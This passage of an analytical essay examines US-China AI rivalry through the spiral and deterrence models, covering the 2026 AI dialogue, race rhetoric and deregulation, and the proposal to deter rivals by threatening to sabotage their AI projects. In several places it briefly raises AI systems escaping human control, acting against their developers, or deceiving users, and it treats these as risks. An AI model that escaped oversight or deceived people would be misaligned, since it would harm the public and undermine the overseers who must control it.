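The greatest difference from the Cold War is that AI might harm the country that builds it, whereas nuclear weapons were dangerous mainly because someone might use them. Rendall and colleagues worry that people could lose control of a superintelligence, whichever country made it. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control". Fear restrained Cold War leaders when they could see that their next step might start a war, but AI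 developers may get no such obvious warning.

This danger means a government must be more certain that its rival is expansionist before it chooses firmness. Suppose again that mistaken firmness and mistaken restraint each cause a loss of 6, so that the break-even point is 50 percent. Now suppose that firmness means racing, and that racing adds an expected loss of 3 because people might lose control of AI. The break-even point rises to 75 percent if restraint would avoid that danger entirely, but only to 60 percent if an expansionist rival would race on alone and create the same danger.

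People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about racing, because they expect different things of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work, making an American victory less dangerous than a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would use the time that way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human goals.

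## What does each model advise for describing and managing the AI competition?

The United States and China must each decide how to manage the AI competition before they have proof of what the other wants. The spiral and deterrence models each provide advice on both what a government should say and what it should build. Either country could follow either model, but the advice is easier to describe for the United States because it is ahead and debates its choices in public.

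### A policy for a frightened rival

If China mainly wants security, American officials should stop calling the competition a race for dominance. A Chinese leader who hears that phrase has to consider what would happen to China if America won. Officials could instead name a narrower goal, such as preventing any country from using AI to coerce another.

They should also explain which danger each of their defensive steps addresses and what China could do to make the step unnecessary. Explaining helps less with measures that China already understands correctly, such as the chip controls.

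In Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), a former Pentagon official similarly advises American officials to ask, before each new tariff, military exercise or arms sale, how it makes the United States more secure and how it affects China's view of American intentions. When China makes an unwelcome move, they should ask how far it is responding to something the United States did. The official worries that neither country's aims are purely defensive, but thinks the questions are still useful because people with defensive aims in both capitals work in systems that reward them for sounding tough.

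The policy also calls for limited restraint by both sides. As in Osgood's plan, each government would take a small step and go further only if the other responded in kind. For example, both could promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions or not to use it against each other's early-warning systems.

Finally, the two governments need a way to correct misreadings. Suppose an AI system breaks into a Chinese power company and investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States. The attacker could be the US government, a criminal using an American model, or a model acting against its developer's wishes. If Beijing can ask about the attack within hours, Washington can investigate and send computer records that Chinese experts can check. A denial alone would help much less, because a guilty government would deny it too.

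If this diagnosis is wrong and China is expansionist, Beijing will take advantage of American restraint. It might make matching promises, break them in secret and use the time to catch up. The damage depends on what the United States has given up. Officials can reverse a change in language in a day, but a year without training the largest models could give China the lead. If AI can improve itself, the United States might never regain the lead.

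### A policy for an expansionist rival

If China wants to expand, the United States should keep its lead, state its red lines and avoid concessions that suggest weakness.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took much of this position in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. Three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the Commerce Department tightened the chip limits, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad.

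A red line is an act that a government has said it will punish. Washington might draw red lines against the theft of America's most advanced AI models, an AI-run attack on power stations or hospitals, or the use of force against Taiwan. It would have to say clearly how it would respond to each act, and then respond that way if China crossed the line. If China crossed one line without punishment, it would have reason to doubt the threats behind the others.

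Whether a concession suggests weakness depends largely on how it comes about. If China cuts off critical minerals and the United States then loosens its chip limits, Beijing may conclude that pressure works. The same change carries less risk if Washington makes it without being threatened, or trades it for something of similar value.

If China is frightened, this policy will make it more so. Beijing would see it as a plan to keep China permanently weak, and might spend more on chips, automate its forces sooner and spy more. American officials could easily take each of these responses as proof that they had been right about China. A faster race would also leave both countries less time to make their own AI safe. As a precaution, officials could write down in advance what Chinese behavior would change their minds.

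### How each side describes the competition

The way a government describes the competition matters because both the rival and the public act on that description. The United States titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who helps run a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the aim of "winning the AI race" brought AI to the center of the rivalry between the two countries. According to Xiao, many people in China believe that American talk of security hides an intention to contain China's development.

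Official Chinese language is milder. At the November summit, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But mild language from the country that is behind proves little, and Chinese officials are not always mild. Allison Abbe notes in *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a US Army War College Press monograph, that they call the United States the "strong enemy", while the American secretary of war calls China the "pacing threat".

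President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In September 2026 he agreed with Xi to set up a system for warning each other of AI incidents. But he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leadership is a less threatening aim than dominance, because a country can lead without endangering its rival.

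A rival's reading of any of these statements depends on what it wants and fears:

| Statement | What a frightened rival might conclude | What an expansionist rival might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is in a race for "global dominance" (AI Action Plan, 2025) | Restraint will not make us safe | The Americans are determined, so a challenge may be costly |
| New guardrails might threaten American leadership (Trump, September 2026) | The Americans will accept danger to stay ahead | The Americans will not slow down for the sake of talks |
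| AI must always remain under human control (Xi, November 2026) | The Chinese also fear accidents | The Chinese may accept limits that we can evade |

The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue".

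Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. A promise about SI might therefore cover every military AI program or only systems not yet built. Vague terms are a problem for both policies because they make reassurance easier to misread and red lines easier to cross by accident.

### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

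Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more concerned with how talk of an AI race affects domestic policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. That year, for example, members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

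Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

1. Moving faster produces a lasting lead. He replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.
2. Rules slow developers down. He replies that clear rules can help them by reducing uncertainty about what the law requires.
3. The country is safer if it moves faster without rules. He replies that unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, could later help small groups make biological weapons, and might eventually escape human control.

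If each country drops its safety rules for fear that the other will get ahead, both end up less safe. This works like the security dilemma, although neither country has to build a weapon.

Abiri's case against the first two assumptions is inconclusive. Systems with similar test scores can differ more in what they can do than the scores suggest, and even a few months' lead could be valuable if AI speeds up AI research. He acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. Talk of a race does not always defeat regulation, since Congress did not pass the ten-year ban. But Trump's reluctance to add guardrails follows the reasoning Abiri describes.

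Playing down a real threat would also do harm. If China is expansionist, officials who avoid alarming language may struggle to get money for defenses, and companies may see little reason to protect their models from spies. British leaders who hoped for the best from Hitler left themselves less time to rearm. A government that kept quiet about Chinese hacking to seem friendly would leave its citizens exposed.

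But officials can describe a threat without calling for dominance. They can say which networks Chinese hackers entered, what they took and how companies should protect themselves. A serious threat can even justify regulation, because a government that fears Chinese spies has good reason to require AI companies to secure their models and report thefts. Talk of a race weakens regulation mainly when people assume that every rule slows the country down and none protects its lead.

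### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work as follows:

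1. One country begins a project that could give it superintelligence and, with it, power over everyone else.
2. Its rivals cannot accept this. If the project succeeds, they may be at its mercy, and if its developers lose control of the AI, everyone may be in danger.
3. The rivals can stop the project. They might start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil the training of the model. If those failed, they could attack the power supply or bomb the data center.
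4. The first country expects this, so it does not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think countries are already in this position, because data centers are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how a conflict would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals verify what AI projects are doing.

This is a policy of deterrence, but it does not depend on the deterrence model's view of the rival. A country that wants only security could make the threat, and both the United States and China would be vulnerable to it. The policy also conflicts with the deterrence policy of keeping a lead if the United States extends that lead to dominance, because other countries would then have reason to sabotage the American project.

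The proposal could calm a frightened state, because a government that knows it can stop its rival's project has less need for a crash program of its own. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, a believable threat of sabotage would reduce both the gain from racing ahead and the loss from falling behind, so the two sides could stay at peace despite more mistrust.

The threat could also start a spiral, because a bid for dominance is hard to recognize. A large nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company training a model for its customers may use the same chips and methods as a government seeking dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance. If a rival's spies identified all 20 but also wrongly suspected 10 percent of the other 980, then 98 of the 118 projects they suspected, or about five in six, would be innocent. The victim of a mistaken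 attack would see it as unprovoked aggression and might retaliate.

Fear of sabotage could do harm even if nobody attacked. A country might hide its data centers, put them underground, spread them out or hurry to finish a project before a rival could stop it. These are sensible precautions for a company that fears hackers, but a government secretly seeking dominance would take them too, so each one would give the rival another reason to strike early.

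Verification could reduce false alarms, but it would require countries to cooperate while threatening each other's data centers. The threat may also fail against the country that is most important to stop. If the developers have copied their model to several places, destroying one data center will only delay them. The proposal is therefore most promising when projects are large, visible and slow, and most dangerous when they are small or easy to hide.

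### Does taking the rival's perspective help?

Spiral theorists often recommend empathy because a leader who sees the world as the rival does should notice the rival's fear. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this idea on members of the public in China and the United States in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They encouraged some participants to take the other country's perspective and studied how this affected the participants' policy preferences.

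Participants in both countries, especially China, showed signs of the thinking that drives a security dilemma. Taking the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often toward escalation instead of cooperation. According to *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024), the direction of the change depended on what participants already believed about the adversary. This is likely because people who think a rival is hostile imagine hostile thoughts when they take its perspective.

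The participants were ordinary citizens, not foreign policymakers. But leaders also enter a crisis with firm beliefs about the other side, so the result is a good reason to doubt that empathy is a safe remedy. Landau-Wells also describes an experiment by Casler and Groves in which perspective taking made Americans more cooperative only if they had particular partisan leanings.

In an experiment with 839 Americans, Landau-Wells then tested whether people who try to understand someone else's fears succeed. Half the participants rated the dangers they saw in either climate change or illegal immigration on nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had plausibly given, and compared the guesses with randomly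 chosen answers.

Participants who themselves thought the issue was dangerous guessed what worried people thought more accurately than chance. Those who did not were right less often than chance, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They were evidently trying, but had the wrong picture of worried people's views. Sharing a political party or ideology mattered less than sharing the belief in danger. Asking participants to think first about the worried people's emotions did not make them significantly more accurate.

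This is a serious problem for the spiral model's remedy. American officials who are sure that their AI programs do not threaten China most need to understand Chinese fears, but may be the least able to guess them. The experiment did not involve foreign governments, and officials have intelligence reports that the participants lacked. But the participants had an easier task in other ways, because nobody was trying to deceive them and they were judging other Americans on familiar subjects.

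Abbe calls a similar difficulty a paradox, because competition makes it more important to judge a rival accurately but also increases the biases that make judgment inaccurate. She writes that taking the adversary's perspective can make security-dilemma thinking worse when people already feel threatened. She therefore recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence about what the rival thinks, testing assumptions against it and revising those that fail.

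Abbe thinks the United States is poorly prepared for this. Few Americans speak a Chinese language, and travel between the countries has declined since 2020. She recommends that the government:

1. teach officials about the history and culture of rivals and allies;
2. recruit people who can shift between points of view, such as those who grew up in two cultures;
3. build checks into planning, such as asking a team to imagine that its plan has failed and explain why;
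4. slow down decisions and make sure that staff get enough rest;
5. pay for language training and study abroad.

Abbe bases part of her case on average differences between Western and East Asian participants in psychology experiments. For instance, she reports that Americans more readily attribute behavior to a person's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. Such averages are a weak guide to what Xi or any other leader believes. But her practical advice does not depend on them, because knowing a rival's language and checking assumptions would help in any rivalry.

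Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer provide further support for slowing decisions down. In *Shooting from the Hip*, they argue that the deterrence model comes naturally to people who rely on intuition, while careful thought tends to lead people toward diplomacy. They found support for this in an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the records of Cold War officials and a case study of Reagan. They suggest that this intuition may have evolved because standing firm often worked, and they do not conclude that it is wrong. But if military AI leaves leaders with less time to think, it may push them toward firmness whether or not firmness is the right response to the rival.

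### The AI dialogue of 2026

Direct talks can give each side evidence that it could not get by imagining the other's views. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government that believes in the deterrence model would therefore also have a reason to talk.

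The talks moved slowly over the summer and faster in the fall:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| May | The governments agree in Beijing to start talks on AI safety. |
| September, before the Washington summit | Officials hold the first AI dialogue, as part of their trade talks. |
| September 23–25 | Xi visits Washington. The governments formally set up the dialogue and agree to create a channel for AI incidents. |
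| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI. |

The September dialogue was part of the two countries' regular economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that month and that officials discussed a communication channel for AI. The summit statement then scheduled another exchange for November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to reach an understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible.

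Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a purpose that a spiral theorist would welcome. He also said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

Afterward Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the commitment in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down a single drone might violate the broader version but not the narrower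 one.

Xinhua reported Xi's call for human control of AI but did not mention a specific agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the commitment will work. The commitment is also hard to verify, because an outside inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer is making a decision or only approving a machine's recommendation. An expansionist state could make the same promise, so the promise reveals little about either country's aims.

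The incident channel is equally unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Xinhua and AsiaOne reports on the summit did not mention a separate working session of the dialogue.

Details like these will decide whether the channel works in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Xiao points to a possible obstacle. Western governments tend to think that rules and regular contact can build trust, while Chinese officials more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. In August 2022, Beijing canceled several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited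 Taiwan. If China treats the AI channel the same way, the channel could close just when misreadings are most likely.

Xiao's own proposal is for the two countries to exchange information about AI failures and accidents, discuss how people misuse models and agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses. This would not depend on trust, and the aim would be to make miscalculation less likely while the competition continued.

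### Policies that suit either kind of rival

If China is a mixed state, the United States needs policies that deter it without frightening it further. Such policies may also suit a government that does not know which model fits. Some of the options come close:

| Policy | If China is frightened | If China is expansionist | Does it suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of racing for dominance | Confirms its fears | Adds little to American strength | No |
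| A pause by the United States alone | May reassure it | Gives it time to catch up | No |
| Threats to sabotage AI projects | May calm it or start a spiral | May deter it | Uncertain |
| Protecting model weights | Threatens it very little | Denies it stolen technology | Yes |
| Sharing safety tests and incident reports | Reduces accidents and misreadings | Reduces accidents, if the United States shares carefully | Yes |
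| Mutual limits that both sides can verify | Reassure it | Restrain it, or expose its cheating | Yes, where verification is possible |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them gets most of the model's value without paying to develop it. Better locks, background checks and computer security therefore help a country keep its lead without giving it new means of attack. They resemble Jervis's fortress more than almost anything else in AI does. A country would want them even if its only enemies were criminals. But they also reduce transparency, because a well-guarded laboratory is harder for a nervous rival to observe.

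Sharing safety findings makes sense even with a hostile rival, because a Chinese AI that escaped human control could harm Americans. But some findings are safer to share than others. Tests that reveal whether a model deceives its users would help China avoid an accident without adding much to its power. A method that makes models more reliable could also make them better weapons, and a list of newly discovered software flaws would help a hacker. A country may also race faster if it thinks it has made AI safe, which is dangerous.

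Mutual limits are the best of these policies if each side can check that the other is complying. A frightened state could see that its rival was holding back, and an expansionist state that cheated would soon be caught. But inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can judge what an AI model is for. Limits on AI would probably have to begin with large data centers and their chips, which inspectors can count, and would become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.
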